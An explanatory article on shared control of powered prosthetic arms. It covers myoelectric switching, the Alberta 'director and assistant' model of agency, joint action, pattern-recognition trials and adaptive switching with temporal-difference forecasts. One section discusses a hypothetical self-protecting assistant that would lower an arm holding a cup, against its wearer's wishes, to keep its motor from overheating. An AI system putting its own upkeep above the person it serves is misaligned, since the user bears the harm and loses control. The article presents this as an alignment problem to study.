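# Director and assistant: how a person and an adaptive machine share control of one device

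## The two roles and the device they share

In shared control, commands from a person and a machine jointly determine how one device moves. The machine may only steady the person's movements, or it may also learn from the person, predict what the person will do next and pursue goals of its own. Researchers at the University of Alberta working on powered prosthetic arms named the person in such a pair the *director* and the machine the *assistant*.

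Suppose someone who has lost an arm above the elbow wants to lift a cup of coffee with a prosthesis that has a motorized elbow, wrist and hand. Most of the muscles that once moved the wrist and fingers were in the forearm, so they are gone. Pilarski and Hebert explain in the textbook chapter *Upper and Lower Limb Robotic Prostheses* (2017) that electrodes may be able to pick up a distinct command at only one or two places in the remaining upper arm. The person may therefore have to control three joints with one or two muscles.

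### From muscle to motor

When a muscle contracts, it changes the electrical potential at the skin above it. Metal electrodes measure this change from inside the socket, the moulded shell that holds the prosthesis on the stump. The technique is called electromyography (EMG), and using its signals to operate a device is called *myoelectric control*. For an above-elbow amputation, the electrodes typically sit over the biceps and triceps. Electronics in the prosthesis amplify and filter the signals and translate them into motor commands.

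In conventional myoelectric control the translation is fixed. If *b* and *t* are the strengths of the biceps and triceps signals, the speed of the joint can be as simple as

*v* = *g*(*b* − *t*),

where *g* is a gain that the prosthetist sets for the individual wearer. Tensing the biceps drives the joint one way, tensing the triceps drives it the other way, and relaxing both stops it.

To control more than one joint, prostheses usually rely on *sequential switching*. The two muscles drive one joint at a time, and a separate signal, often a co-contraction (tensing both muscles at once), passes control to the next joint in a fixed list. *New insights into muscle activity associated with phantom hand movements* describes six people with above-elbow amputations, five of whom used a myoelectric prosthesis every day. These five opened and closed the hand with one muscle or the other and co-contracted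 to switch between the hand and the wrist. One of them had a more advanced hand with separately moving fingers and also had to co-contract repeatedly to step through the finger configurations.

Suppose the person wants to lift the cup and the list runs elbow, wrist, hand, and then elbow again. The person straightens the elbow to reach out, switches, turns the wrist, switches, opens the hand, closes it around the cup, and switches a third time, back to the elbow, to begin the lift. As the elbow bends, the forearm and cup tilt. A natural arm corrects this by moving the wrist at the same time. Here the person has to stop, switch to the wrist, level the cup, and then switch twice more to get back to the elbow. The first of those two switches selects the hand, where a stray contraction would open the fingers. Moving the shoulder or leaning the trunk can offset some of the tilt.

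Because the list runs in one direction, going from any joint to another and back takes as many switches as there are joints in the list. Each added joint therefore adds a switch to every correction. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025), a review, gives up to ten powered degrees of freedom (independent directions of movement) for the LUKE arm, a commercial prosthesis. Under plain sequential switching, a round trip through a list of ten would take ten switches. *Bring Your Own Grasp Generator* (2025) describes the scheme as complex and unintuitive once the number of joints grows. It also takes practice, and Heerschop, van der Sluis and Bongers noted in *Transfer of mode switching performance* (2021) that hardly anyone had studied how to train it.

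One patient in *Long-Term Functional and Clinical Outcome of Combined Targeted Muscle Reinnervation and Osseointegration* used this arrangement. He was a 36-year-old farm worker with about six centimetres of upper-arm bone left after an accident in 2018. Electrodes on his chest and remaining shoulder muscle gave him two signals, and he switched among all the joints of the prosthesis by co-contraction. He wore it from morning to evening but still needed other people's help, partly because of the control scheme and partly because the harness that held the prosthesis in place immobilized his shoulder.

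It is hard to say how many people give up on such arms because of poor control. Pilarski and Hebert cite older studies in which 25 to 50 per cent of wearers rejected electrically powered prostheses, and another, of injured workers, in which 83 per cent accepted them. The reported reasons for rejection include weight, fragility and the lack of any sense of touch, as well as poor control. Their chapter also reports that wearers often ignore functions their arm already has because reaching them is too complicated.

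### Why the machine gets part of the work

Handing work to a machine is one of several remedies. Surgeons can create more signals by redirecting the nerves that once served the hand to spare muscles, where electrodes can read the contractions. Engineers can get more out of the existing signals with pattern-recognition software, which learns the overall pattern of muscle activity a wearer produces for each intended movement. Both help, but in 2017 Pilarski and Hebert found that wearers could still direct only one movement at a time, or two in promising cases. The raw signal has not improved much since then. *Voluntary Triggering of Shared-Autonomous Prosthetic Control via IMU-Based Motion Gestures* (2026) still describes EMG as noisy, sensitive to fatigue and less viable for people with above-elbow amputations.

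The machine can supply the commands for which the person has no signal to spare. A simple version needs no learning. *Upper limb prostheses*, a review of current devices, describes prosthetic elbows that follow the wearer's shoulder according to a model of how the two joints move together in people with intact arms. This reduced the trunk movements that wearers otherwise make to compensate. In *Continuous Wrist Control on the Hannes Prosthesis* (2025), software uses images from a camera in the hand to steer the wrist continuously while the wearer reaches for an object. In the 2026 work on motion gestures, a shoulder shrug, a flap of the elbow or a shake of the wrist triggers an autonomous prosthetic hand. The person can then use their few signals for decisions that only they can make, such as which object to take and when.

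The drawback is that the machine now has to infer what the user intends. A wrist that automatically keeps a cup level helps someone who wants to drink but hinders someone who wants to pour. Two muscle signals are not always enough to distinguish the two, and Pilarski and Hebert point out that no sensor directly records a user's intent, which is often hard even to define.

### Tight and loose coupling

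How much a wrong guess matters depends on how the person and the machine are connected. Two partners are *tightly coupled* when they are linked so continuously that each one's actions immediately change what the other can do. A prosthetic arm and its wearer are tightly coupled. If the motor turns the elbow, the hand moves, the load on the stump shifts, and the wearer's next contraction acts from the new position. The arm also has to respond quickly, and Pilarski and Hebert give 100 to 125 milliseconds as the ideal limit on the delay between a wearer's contraction and the arm's movement.

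A desktop computer is *loosely coupled* to its user. Its output waits on the screen, and the user can correct it, ignore it or leave the room. In *Communicative Capital for Prosthetic Agents*, Pilarski, Sutton and colleagues (2017) judged how tightly a device is coupled to its user mainly by its availability. A computer is not always available, a smartphone is available more of the time, and a body-worn prosthesis almost always is. The researchers expected this constant contact to give the brain its best chance of adapting to the device. It also removes the safety margin that a screen provides, because a prosthetic elbow that moves wrongly can spill the wearer's coffee before they can stop it.

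The same situation arises with powered wheelchairs that help to steer, exoskeletons that add force to a person's own movements, computer cursors that people move with recorded brain activity, and vehicles that the driver and software both steer.

An early version of the idea appears in J. C. R. Licklider's *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), which proposed a partnership with "very close coupling" between people and computers. Licklider illustrated the lack of such coupling with a commander who tries to direct a battle by computer. The commander formulates the problem today, spends tomorrow with a programmer and next week receives a sheet of paper 20 feet long, full of numbers. Licklider also logged his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went into getting into a position to think, by looking things up, converting data and plotting graphs. He was the only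 subject and admitted that the sample was inadequate. Still, anyone who has to select joints one after another to lift a cup has much the same problem.

Licklider distinguished his proposal from the "mechanically extended man", in which the machine only extends a person's arm or eye. His computers would answer questions, run simulations and evaluate courses of action in an elementary way. People would set the goals, "at least in the early years". The Alberta researchers added to this partnership by giving the computer goals of its own.

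### Director and assistant

The *director* is the human partner, whose goals the device is meant to serve. The *assistant* is the machine partner, made up of the device and the learning system that helps control it. The terms come from office life. Pilarski and colleagues compared a good prosthesis to a company director's executive assistant, who needs few instructions because they can forecast what the director will want. They also called a conventional prosthetic arm with a fixed controller an assistant, placing it lowest on a scale of *agency*, the degree to which a system can have, seek and achieve goals.

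The idea first appeared in a workshop paper on machine interfaces to the nervous system, *Prosthetic Devices as Goal-Seeking Agents* (Pilarski, Sutton and Mathewson, 2015), whose main claim, already present in its title, is that a prosthesis can usefully count as an agent with goals. The names "director" and "assistant" were probably in use by 2016. *Building Communicative Capital during Human-Machine Collaboration*, an undated set of slides by Pilarski and Sutton, includes an item from February of that year and a diagram with columns headed "System 1 (Director)" and "System 2 (Assistant)". The slides credit the 2015 paper beside the diagram, so the two terms may be as old as that paper. The 2017 report defined both roles at length. The journal version, *Communicative capital* (Mathewson, Parker and colleagues, 2022), dropped the names in favour of the human and the machine, and made their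 "shared agency" the central term. Adam Parker, an author of both versions, later argued for treating such devices as partners instead of tools in a doctoral thesis, *Learning to Partner* (Parker, 2024).

The terms "director" and "assistant" describe who works for whom. Once the machine has goals too, this distinction is more useful than the one between "human" and "machine", which describes what the two partners are made of.

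Stating those goals exactly requires three more terms. A *policy* is a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. The formula *v* = *g*(*b* − *t*) is a very rigid policy that converts two muscle signals into a motor speed. A learning assistant has a policy that changes with experience and may take in much more, such as the angle of every joint, the temperature of the motors or the picture from a camera. The director also has a policy, in the sense that the person responds to what the arm does in a more or less consistent way.

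A *reward* is a number that an agent receives after acting and that tells it how well it is doing. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning on which the Alberta group draws, the agent adjusts its policy so as to collect as much reward as it can over time. Formally it tries to make the expected value of

*r*₁ + *γr*₂ + *γ*²*r*₃ + …

as large as possible, where *r*₁ is the next reward, *r*₂ the one after it, and so on. The discount factor *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The learner does not need to know where the numbers come from. They could come from a sensor, or from a button that the director presses to show approval.

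A *cost function* is a formula that measures how bad an outcome is for one agent, and the agent tries to keep that value small. Control engineers tend to use costs and reinforcement learning researchers tend to use rewards, but a minus sign turns one into the other. For the person with the cup, the cost might add up spilled coffee, time and muscular effort, each with its own weight. Nobody can observe these weights directly, so the assistant's designer has to estimate them or let the assistant learn about them from the director's behaviour and approval.

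### Partly divergent goals

The director and the assistant each have a cost function, and the two can differ. In the 2017 report's example, the assistant starts out with the goal of protecting itself, by keeping its motors from overheating and its battery from running flat, and it also seeks the director's approval. Seeking approval means that approval serves as a reward, and the learning system changes its policy to get more of it.

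Suppose the director is holding the full cup in the air with the elbow bent while someone clears a space on the table. In an elbow without a lock, the motor has to push against the weight the whole time, and it heats up. Let *h* be the extra heat from holding on, *c* the weight that heat has in the assistant's cost function, and *p* the cost to the assistant of the disapproval it would receive for lowering the arm. If nothing else counts, the assistant does better by its own measure to lower the arm whenever

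*ch* > *p*.

The director's cost function has no term for motor temperature. In it, lowering the arm now means coffee on the floor.

These goals diverge only partly. During an ordinary lift the motor stays cool, and the same movement suits both cost functions. The director also needs a working motor tomorrow, so setting *c* to zero would not simply serve the director's interests. The goals conflict at particular moments, over how much weight the arm's condition should get against what the director wants right now. Who prevails then depends partly on *arbitration*, the rule that sets how much each partner's command counts at each moment.

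Pilarski and colleagues expected the gap to narrow with use. They suggested that the director's instructions could override the assistant's own goals, and that the assistant could adapt its behaviour to the director's goals as it learned them. They had no experiment in which a self-protecting arm learned to behave that way. Mathewson and colleagues left the motors and the battery out of the 2022 version, and listed how to align human and machine goals among the problems for future work.

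## What separates an assistant from a tool

A prosthetic arm with a fixed controller ranks lowest on the Alberta group's scale of agency. Pilarski and colleagues described the rest of the scale using five attributes, which the director and the assistant can each have in different combinations. They did not consider the list complete.

### Five attributes of agency

A device that always responds to the same input in the same way is a *mechanism*. Examples are the arm that converts the difference between two muscle signals into a motor speed, and the body-powered hook, which the wearer opens by pulling on a cable with the shoulder. The rule that links input to output does not change, even after years of use.

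A device *adapts over time* if its rule changes with experience and the change lasts. Pattern-recognition software adapts only in scheduled sessions, when the wearer demonstrates each movement. Adaptive switching, which reorders the arm's list of joints by predicting which one the wearer will want next, keeps adapting during ordinary use.

An agent *has a goal* when it tries to improve some measure of its own situation. Every wearer has one, whatever arm they use. Among devices, the Alberta group's example is an experimental controller that learns to move the joints with the wearer's approval as its reward. This differs only narrowly from mere adaptation, since training a classifier also reduces a number, its error on the wearer's examples. The difference is that the controller's reward depends on what the arm's own movements bring about, and not just on how well the software labels examples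 it has been given.

The remaining two attributes concern what one partner assumes about the other. A partner may *model the other as adapting* and choose its signals accordingly. For example, a person who knows that the software in their pattern-recognition arm is learning from their demonstration tries to produce clearer contractions than they otherwise would. The arm would have the same attribute if it predicted that the wearer's habits would shift in response to its behaviour and, for instance, delayed a change that would disrupt a habit the wearer had just formed.

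Finally, a partner may *model the other as having a goal*. Pilarski and colleagues called this a preliminary theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and aims to someone else. They described another group's humanoid robot, which assembled a toy with a person. Neither could reach the other's part of the workspace, so both had to act. The robot inferred from context what the person was trying to do, chose a suitable action, and announced its intention through a speech synthesizer. The Alberta researchers left such models for prosthetic arms to future work.

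The attributes of the two partners are linked. Once an arm starts to adapt, its wearer can start to think of it as adapting, so one software change may raise the agency of both.

### Capacity and communicative capital

*Capacity* is how well the partnership performs on a stated measure, such as the time it takes to lift a cup or the number of movements the wearer can command. *Maximum capacity* is the best performance the two could reach together, and *realized capacity* is their current performance. If a new wearer needs 30 seconds to lift the cup but could eventually do it in 12 with the same arm, the partnership can still improve by 18 seconds. It may approach its maximum faster on one measure than on another. Pilarski and colleagues pointed out that someone can pick up new tasks quickly and still take a long time to stop watching the hand, or to feel that the arm is part of their body.

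A *capacity function* relates agency to maximum capacity. If *A*_d is the director's agency and *A*_a the assistant's, the scheme amounts to

*C*_max = *f*(*A*_d + *A*_a),

with a separate curve *f* for each measure. The shape of the curve depends on the task, the device and the surroundings, and the designer may not know it.

A pair moves from its realized capacity towards its maximum by building *communicative capital*, which consists of the predictions, conventions and models of each other that the partners develop by interacting. Mathewson and colleagues located this capital in the memories of both partners. Resetting the arm's software would therefore erase the arm's share and leave the wearer with expectations that no longer fit.

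Capital can form only if at least one partner can adapt. With a conventional arm, that partner is the wearer, who learns, for instance, to judge what the arm is doing from the sound and vibration of its motors. The partners need not know that they are building capital. Pilarski and colleagues give the example of people whose brain hemispheres surgeons had separated to treat epilepsy. Experimenters showed a number to the right hemisphere, which could not speak. Patients eventually found a way to say the number aloud. The head nodded that many times, and the left hemisphere, which could speak, counted the nods. The left hemisphere seemed unaware of the arrangement.

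Building capital takes effort, much as it takes time to define a word that will shorten the rest of a conversation. Training a pattern-recognition arm takes a minute or two. If the training saves six seconds on every lift of a cup, the wearer recovers the time spent on a two-minute session after 20 lifts, provided the arm does not need retraining before then. Some of the effort is ongoing, as when a director makes each movement a little clearer than necessary so that the assistant can read it.

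### Can more agency make the pair worse?

Pilarski and colleagues claimed that the pair's maximum capacity "strictly increases" when the assistant seeks goals and the director treats it as a goal-seeker. They reasoned that reward gives the director a new way to shape the arm's behaviour to suit their own tasks and circumstances. Mathewson and colleagues repeated the claim in 2022 without the word "strictly". They also acknowledged that partners who interfere with each other can achieve less together than the sum of what each could do separately.

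Part of the 2017 claim is correct. If a goal-seeking arm can still behave exactly like a fixed one whenever that is best, its best possible performance is at least as good as the fixed arm's. It may be no better, because a fixed controller is already optimal for some tasks. And an arm with its own goals will not always do what is best for the director, as when the elbow lowers a full cup to cool its motor.

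The 2022 concession is harder to fit into the scheme than it first appears. Suppose the director has an agency of 16 and the assistant has an agency of 9, both made-up values. If *f* squares its input, the partners score 256 and 81 separately and 625 together, far more than the sum of their separate scores. If *f* takes the square root, they score 4 and 3 separately and only 5 together, which is less than the sum. So a curve that flattens out can produce a disappointing partnership, but the pair still does better than the director alone, as it does with every rising curve.

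With a prosthesis, the important case is when the pair does worse than the director alone. A prosthetic arm can't lift a cup by itself, so the "sum of the separate abilities" is whatever the person can do without it. If the wrist keeps itself level while its wearer tries to pour, the pair can do worse than that, or at least worse than the same person would do with a wrist that didn't move. No increasing function of total agency can represent this. The formula would need another term for how well the two partners' behaviour fits together, and neither version of the scheme has one.

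Mathewson and Pilarski found in 2016 that human feedback could improve the training of a robot arm but could also demand more thought from the person giving it. The 2022 article lists this among the limitations of the approach, and adds that people often expect a machine to behave as a mechanism. They then have to do their own part of the task while keeping track of what the machine has learned. If it learns too slowly, they may stop engaging with it. An arm with more agency could therefore be faster to use but take more mental effort.

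### Measuring agency

The diagrams in both versions of the paper stack the attributes like blocks and add up their heights. But agency has no unit, and nobody has established that adapting and having a goal are quantities of the same kind. Pilarski and colleagues raised this problem, asking whether agency is better treated as a smooth scale or as separate blocks without a measure, and whether experimenters can adjust its amount precisely in either partner. They also asked whether each task needs its own capacity function, and what to count as the maximum when nobody knows the best possible performance. They left open whether anyone can isolate communicative capital in an experiment, or whether it is mainly a useful way of thinking.

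Without a unit, researchers can only compare versions of a device that differ in one attribute. Pilarski and colleagues recommended using the standard tests that clinics already use, such as moving blocks from one side of a box to the other. Because human abilities can mask a simple assistant's contribution, they also suggested handicapping the director. In one such experiment, people wearing blindfolds and noise-cancelling headphones steered an extra robotic arm and had to rely on the arm's own signals about its surroundings. The opposite approach is a Wizard-of-Oz experiment, in which a hidden person plays the machine so that researchers can study an assistant more capable than any they could build. Mathewson and colleagues later proposed recording where people look. Someone who no longer watches the hand has presumably learned to predict it, so gaze would give at least an indirect measure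 of the capital on the human side.

Parker used this kind of measurement in a 2024 doctoral thesis. Participants wore a brace that held a robotic hand in front of their own, and they tried to move 3D-printed cups without crushing them. One group heard warnings based on predictions the device was still learning to make, while the other heard direct feedback. The results were mixed. People with direct feedback finished faster and crushed fewer cups, but people with predictive feedback spent a smaller share of each movement on grasping and releasing, the two critical phases.

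Most participants believed their feedback was predictive, including those whose feedback was not. This is a problem for the scheme, which adds to the director's agency whenever the director thinks the assistant is adapting. A director can believe this about a mechanism that does not adapt, and the scheme treats correct and mistaken beliefs alike.

### Joint action

Another way to separate an assistant from a tool is to ask whether the two partners really act together. Psychologists use the term *joint action* for people who coordinate their movements in space and time to change something in their environment, as when two people carry a table. Dawson, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Action is a Framework for Understanding Partnerships*, applied the idea to prosthetic arms. They relied on an account that Vesper and colleagues had published in 2010, which has four hallmarks:

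- *Representation.* Each partner holds some internal description of its own task and of the shared goal. A description of the other's task helps but is not essential.
- *Monitoring.* Each partner keeps track of how things are going. For prostheses, Dawson and colleagues took this to include at least the partner's own actions, the other's actions and progress on its own task.
- *Prediction.* Partners anticipate what they or the other will do, when, or with what result.
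- *Coordination smoothers.* These are any other behaviours that make coordination easier, such as exaggerating a movement or giving a signal.

Dawson and colleagues then assessed three ways of controlling an arm. The person showed nearly all the hallmarks in every case. The machine's side looked like this:

| What the machine does | Fixed control with sequential switching | Pattern recognition | Adaptive switching |
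| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Represents its own task and the shared goal | no | possibly | possibly |
| Monitors its own and the person's actions | yes | yes | yes |
| Predicts the person's actions | no | yes | yes |
| Predicts its own actions | no | no | no |
| Makes its actions more predictable | no | yes | yes |
| Sends coordination signals | yes | yes | yes |
| Keeps adapting its predictions during use | no | no | yes |

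None of the three controllers clearly meets the full definition. The fixed controller most likely does not take part in joint action, and using it is closer to ordinary tool use. For the two learning controllers, the answer depends on how the shared goal is described. A pattern-recognition controller may represent the goal of bringing the arm to a certain position, but probably not the goal of picking up an object, because it has no information about the object. Adaptive switching has a little more information, because it receives the positions of the joints and the load on the gripper, and it might infer from these where an object is. Neither controller is likely to represent a goal such as folding a towel.

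Several of these judgements are debatable. For example, Dawson and colleagues credited the fixed controller with monitoring its own task, even though they found that it does not represent that task. Their comparison also left out controllers that learn from reward, which they considered good candidates for partners that represent a goal. The table's widest gap is therefore at the step from adapting to having a goal in the five-attribute scheme.

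The joint-action account does have an advantage over the sum of agency, because it directs attention to how well the partners fit together. Adaptive switching, for example, keeps learning, which counts in its favour, but a list that changes its order is less predictable than a fixed one. The designers compensated by freezing the list from the moment the wearer asks to switch until the chosen joint starts to move. The wearer needs both the learning and the freezing, but only the learning adds agency in the Alberta scheme.

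Dawson and colleagues recommended giving each partner more information about the other. The wearer could receive sounds or touches that convey what the controller is doing as well as what the hand is touching, though too much of this feedback would add to the mental effort that the arm ought to reduce. The researchers also recommended improving the controller's predictions, for instance by adding sensors that provide information about the task or the position of the limb. Pilarski (2024) summarized the advice as more capacity for prediction learning and coordination smoothing.

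### Tool, body part or partner

Mitsunori Toda, a rehabilitation doctor in Kobe, disagrees that a prosthesis should become more of an agent, and wants the person to remain the source of control and the device to amplify what the person does. Toda (2026) made this case in *Who Controls the Prosthetic Leg?* using the example of microprocessor knees, which read their own sensors and adjust how strongly the joint resists bending. In one study Toda cites, people who received such a knee felt more confident and did better on several tests, but moved no more in daily life than before.

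To Toda, this suggests that clinics should train the wearer's control as deliberately as engineers improve the knee. Toda had tried this with two people who had lost both legs above the knee. They learned to balance on shortened prostheses before they received microprocessor knees. Toda presents the general argument as a hypothesis and accepts that two patients cannot show that this order works better. The study of daily activity also ended soon after the fitting, perhaps before old habits had time to change. The argument is also harder to apply to arms. The knee in Toda's example mostly regulates a movement that the wearer's hip produces, but someone with two muscle signals and three motorized joints has too few commands for the joints, and training alone will not supply more.

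Many designers would prefer the prosthesis to become part of the body, rather than a tool or a partner, which is usually called *embodiment*. *Bioengineered Interfaces for Peripheral Nerve Sensory Restoration*, a 2026 review, describes an embodied prosthesis as "an extension instead of a tool" and recommends sensory feedback that matches what the wearer sees. It acknowledges that some people never experience embodiment, even with advanced devices. Control that imitates the body can help at the start. In *Biomimetic versus arbitrary motor control strategies for bionic hand skill learning*, a 2024 trial, people stacked blocks with a bionic hand while doing arithmetic. On the first day of training, the arithmetic disturbed people using body-like control less than those learning arbitrary commands.

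Whether the brain treats a prosthesis as a hand is less certain. *Artificial limb representation in amputees* (2018) reported that when people saw pictures of prostheses, visual areas that respond to hands were more active in those who relied more on their own prosthesis. Maimon-Mor and Makin (2020), in *Is an artificial limb embodied as a hand?*, looked at the pattern of that activity in 32 people with a missing hand and 24 with two hands. In people with two hands, realistic-looking prostheses grouped with hands, and hooks grouped with tools. In prosthesis users, the two kinds of prosthesis grouped together as a separate category, more strongly in people who used a prosthesis more.

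These results count against both the body-part view and the tool view, but they do not support the partner view either. The scans concern how people see prostheses, not how they control them, and only five of the 32 mainly wore a myoelectric arm. *Against cortical reorganisation*, a 2023 review that disputes the link between tool use and embodiment, relies partly on the same scans. A practical objection to embodiment as a design target is that little evidence connected it with everyday behaviour, as *Talking with Your (Artificial) Hands* noted in 2020. Motors and muscle signals do not seem to produce embodiment by themselves. In *Perspectives on the comparative benefits of body-powered and myoelectric upper limb prostheses* (2024), users of the two kinds of arm did not differ significantly in how strongly they felt that the arm belonged to them or that they controlled it.

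An engineer designing the wrist that has to keep the coffee cup level would build it differently under each of the three views. As a tool, the wrist moves only on command and always in the same way, and the effort goes into training the wearer. As a body part, it turns together with the elbow as a natural wrist would, and the wearer feels the tilt through sensors in the hand. As a partner, it also needs a memory of when this wearer likes to have a cup level, a way for the wearer to correct it, and a signal to warn the wearer before it does something unexpected.

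An engineer can combine these features, and people may not keep the categories apart. Hapuarachchi, Inoue and colleagues (2026), in *Movement speed of an autonomous prosthetic limb shapes embodiment*, gave 19 students a virtual forearm that bent towards a target by itself. The students rated how much it felt like part of their body, and also rated it on a questionnaire designed for social robots. The arm felt more like their own when the movement lasted one second than when it was very fast or very slow, and it also seemed more competent than when it moved slowly. The researchers treated the task as a joint action, since the students could see the target and knew where the arm would go. Yet the forearm followed a fixed rule and learned nothing, which makes it a mechanism on the Alberta scale. It was also weightless, and all the students had both arms, so the study cannot show how an amputee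 would judge a real motor pulling on the stump.

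## How the assistant works out what the director wants

Any wrist's controller has to act on what the wearer is trying to do, and often its only direct evidence is a handful of muscle signals. Software can infer more from these signals in three ways. It can learn from labelled examples which contraction goes with which movement, and so identify a movement such as "close the hand". It can learn from ordinary use what the wearer tends to do next, and so make a forecast such as "the hand will move soon". Or it can keep a list of goals the wearer might have, such as "the cup on the right", and work out how probable each one is.

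### Pattern recognition

A pattern-recognition controller reads several muscle signals at once, usually from more electrodes than conventional control needs. The software cuts the signals into short windows, so that it can make a decision at least every quarter of a second. It reduces each window to a list of features, such as the average strength of each signal and the number of times it crosses zero. During training the wearer attempts each movement on request, which gives every window a label, and the software looks for weights that separate the labelled movements. In a linear classifier, one of the simplest kinds, each movement *k* has its own weights *a*ₖ and constant *b*ₖ. For a new window with features *x*, the software computes a score

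*s*ₖ = *a*ₖ · *x* + *b*ₖ

for every movement and picks the movement with the highest score. The strength of the signals then sets the speed. The wearer no longer has to switch between joints, or to tense the biceps without the triceps. Any contraction will do, provided the wearer can repeat it and it differs enough from the others.

A wrong decision in a single window could jerk the arm. Dawson and colleagues mention two common precautions. With majority voting, the controller acts on the most common of its last few decisions. With a velocity ramp, each newly chosen movement starts slowly, so a brief mistake moves the joint only a little. Both precautions also slow the arm's response to correct decisions.

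The best test of pattern recognition in above-elbow amputation is a randomized trial, *Myoelectric Pattern Recognition Outperforms Direct Control for Transhumeral Amputees* (Hargrove, Miller and colleagues, 2017). It compared the method with direct control, in which each pair of muscle signals drives one joint. The eight men who completed the trial had all undergone nerve-redirecting surgery, which gave each man four separate signals instead of two. Under direct control, two signals moved the elbow and two moved the hand, and the men had to switch modes to move the wrist. Under pattern recognition, a grid of electrodes fed a classifier with seven possible outputs: two directions each for elbow, wrist and hand, and no movement. Each man took the same motorized arm home for at least six weeks with each controller, in random order.

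The men took an average of 90 seconds to move three clothespins from a horizontal bar to a vertical one with pattern recognition, and 137 seconds with direct control (*p* = 0.02). They also scored better with pattern recognition on a test of grasping everyday objects (*p* = 0.04). Their scores on that test rose over the weeks at home with pattern recognition but not with direct control, which suggests that they were still learning to use pattern recognition. They moved 13.4 blocks over a low wall with pattern recognition and 15.6 with direct control, but this difference was not significant, and neither was the difference on a rated test of functional tasks. Seven of the eight men preferred pattern recognition, and the eighth had done worse with it on every test. They wore the arm for about as many hours with one controller as with the other.

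The trial had only eight participants, and neither positive result meets the threshold of *p* < 0.0125 that a standard correction for four tests would set. The men also knew which controller they were using. Two of the researchers had a financial interest in a company that sells pattern-recognition controllers, although the trial used none of its products. Still, the results make sense together, because the clothespin task requires the wrist, which direct control could move only after switching, whereas the block task requires only the elbow and hand, which direct control could move simultaneously.

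The trial also showed how much upkeep the method needs. The men could retrain the classifier at home by pressing a switch on the socket, and each did so between 7 and 73 times, with an average of about 33. Some reported that the arm occasionally moved when they had not meant it to, though this also happened with direct control. *Recalibration of myoelectric control with active learning* lists reasons why classifiers get worse over time: muscles grow or waste, people change how they contract them, electrodes shift, and the signals depend on the position of the arm. Someone who trained the classifier with the stump hanging down may produce a different pattern when reaching for a shelf. The classifier must still select one of its seven outputs, and it may select the wrong one.

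Much of the later work tries to make retraining less burdensome. Active learning picks out the examples that would help the classifier most, so the wearer does not have to demonstrate everything again. Other developers update the classifier with data from earlier recalibrations. The Chicago group that ran the trial has also moved on to below-elbow amputation. In *Myoelectric prosthesis hand grasp control following targeted muscle reinnervation*, Simon, Turner and colleagues (2023) studied how people control the grasps of a prosthetic hand after similar surgery. Clinical comparisons remain small. In *Evaluation of EMG pattern recognition for upper limb prosthesis control*, Resnik, Huang and colleagues noted that researchers had reported on the method for decades but had rarely examined its clinical benefits. Their own comparison followed one person.

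However well the classifier works, it stops at the movement and cannot tell pouring from keeping the cup level.

### Learning a forecast from ordinary use

Labelled examples take effort to produce, but ordinary use supplies a kind of label without extra work. If the arm forecasts which joint the wearer will move next, the wearer's movements over the next second or two show whether the forecast was right. The Alberta group built its forecasts from *general value functions*, which predict the discounted future total of any chosen signal.

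Let *Z* be the signal. The total that the arm tries to predict at time *t* is

*G*ₜ = *Z*ₜ₊₁ + *γZ*ₜ₊₂ + *γ*²*Z*ₜ₊₃ + …

This is the sum that a reinforcement learner tries to maximize, with *Z* in place of reward. The general value function *v*(*s*) is the expected value of *G*ₜ when the current state is *s* and behaviour from then on follows a given policy. Suppose *Z* is 1 whenever the hand is moving and 0 otherwise. Then *v*(*s*) is high when the arm is in a state that usually comes shortly before hand movement. The discount factor *γ* sets how far ahead the forecast looks. With *γ* = 0.97 and 20 updates a second, it covers roughly the next 33 steps, or 1.7 seconds.

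The arm does not have to wait for the whole total before it learns. Because *G*ₜ equals *Z*ₜ₊₁ + *γG*ₜ₊₁, two forecasts made one step apart ought to satisfy the same relation. The amount by which they fail to do so is the *temporal-difference error*,

*δ* = *Z*ₜ₊₁ + *γv*(*s*ₜ₊₁) − *v*(*s*ₜ),

and the arm corrects the earlier forecast by adding *αδ* to it, where *α* is a small step size. Say the forecast for hand movement is 2.0 while the gripper approaches a cup. One step later the hand is still motionless, so *Z* is 0, but the gripper is closer and the forecast there is 3.0. The error is 0.97 × 3.0 − 2.0 = 0.91, and with *α* = 0.1 the earlier forecast rises to about 2.09. The arm has learned something about hand movement before the hand has moved.

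An arm with many sensors has far too many states to store a forecast for each. The software therefore divides each sensor's range into bins and describes the state with a long list *x*(*s*) of ones and zeros, called features, that records which combinations of bins are active. The forecast is a weighted sum of these features, *v*(*s*) = *w* · *x*(*s*), and the software learns by changing the weights *w*. It also keeps a fading record of recently active features, the eligibility trace, so that it can use each error to correct the forecasts for the states that led up to it. In the first version that the group used to reorder a prosthesis's list of joints, the software turned 32 signals into 1,306,369 features, of which 169 were active at any moment, and had 20 milliseconds for each update.

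### Adaptive switching

That first version came from Pilarski, Dawson and colleagues (2012), in *Dynamic Switching and Real-time Machine Learning for Improved Human Control*. They gave each joint its own general value function, with *Z* set to 1 while the joint moved, and ranked the joints by forecast. When the user asks to switch, the joint with the largest forecast comes first. When a person reaches for a cup, the hand should move to the top of the list as the gripper gets there.

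The researchers tested the idea on recordings of one able-bodied person using muscle signals to make a table-mounted robot arm carry five balls over a barrier. The person did this ten times, with a fixed list of joints. The software learned from nine recordings and made suggestions for the tenth, and the researchers repeated this until each recording had served once as the test. Compared with the best possible fixed order, the software offered the right joint first 23 per cent more often, which would have cut the expected time between movements by more than 14 per cent. The user never experienced the changing list, though, so the test could not show how a person would react to it.

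In *Application of real-time machine learning to myoelectric prosthesis control*, Edwards, Dawson and colleagues (2016; first published online in 2015) let people use adaptive switching live. Edwards's master's thesis, *Adaptive and Autonomous Switching* (2016), gives the details. The participants were an able-bodied person and a person with an above-elbow amputation who had never used myoelectric control. They first did a simple routine with a robot arm on a table. They opened and closed the hand on one side, swung the arm across, waved the wrist, and swung back. After the first few switches, the right joint was usually at the top of the list, and both participants saved about 20 seconds of switching in each three-minute trial.

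Three able-bodied people then did the ball task, one with experience of myoelectric control and two without. Each trial consisted of five rounds of five balls, and the software began every trial with no stored knowledge. The averages over three trials with each kind of list were:

| | Experienced user | First novice | Second novice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switches, fixed list | 463 | 528 | 503 |
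| Switches, adaptive list | 337 | 359 | 369 |
| Minutes for the task, fixed list | 13.4 | 13.7 | 14.3 |
| Minutes for the task, adaptive list | 11.9 | 12.6 | 14.2 |
| Minutes spent switching, fixed list | 6.5 | 11.0 | 10.5 |
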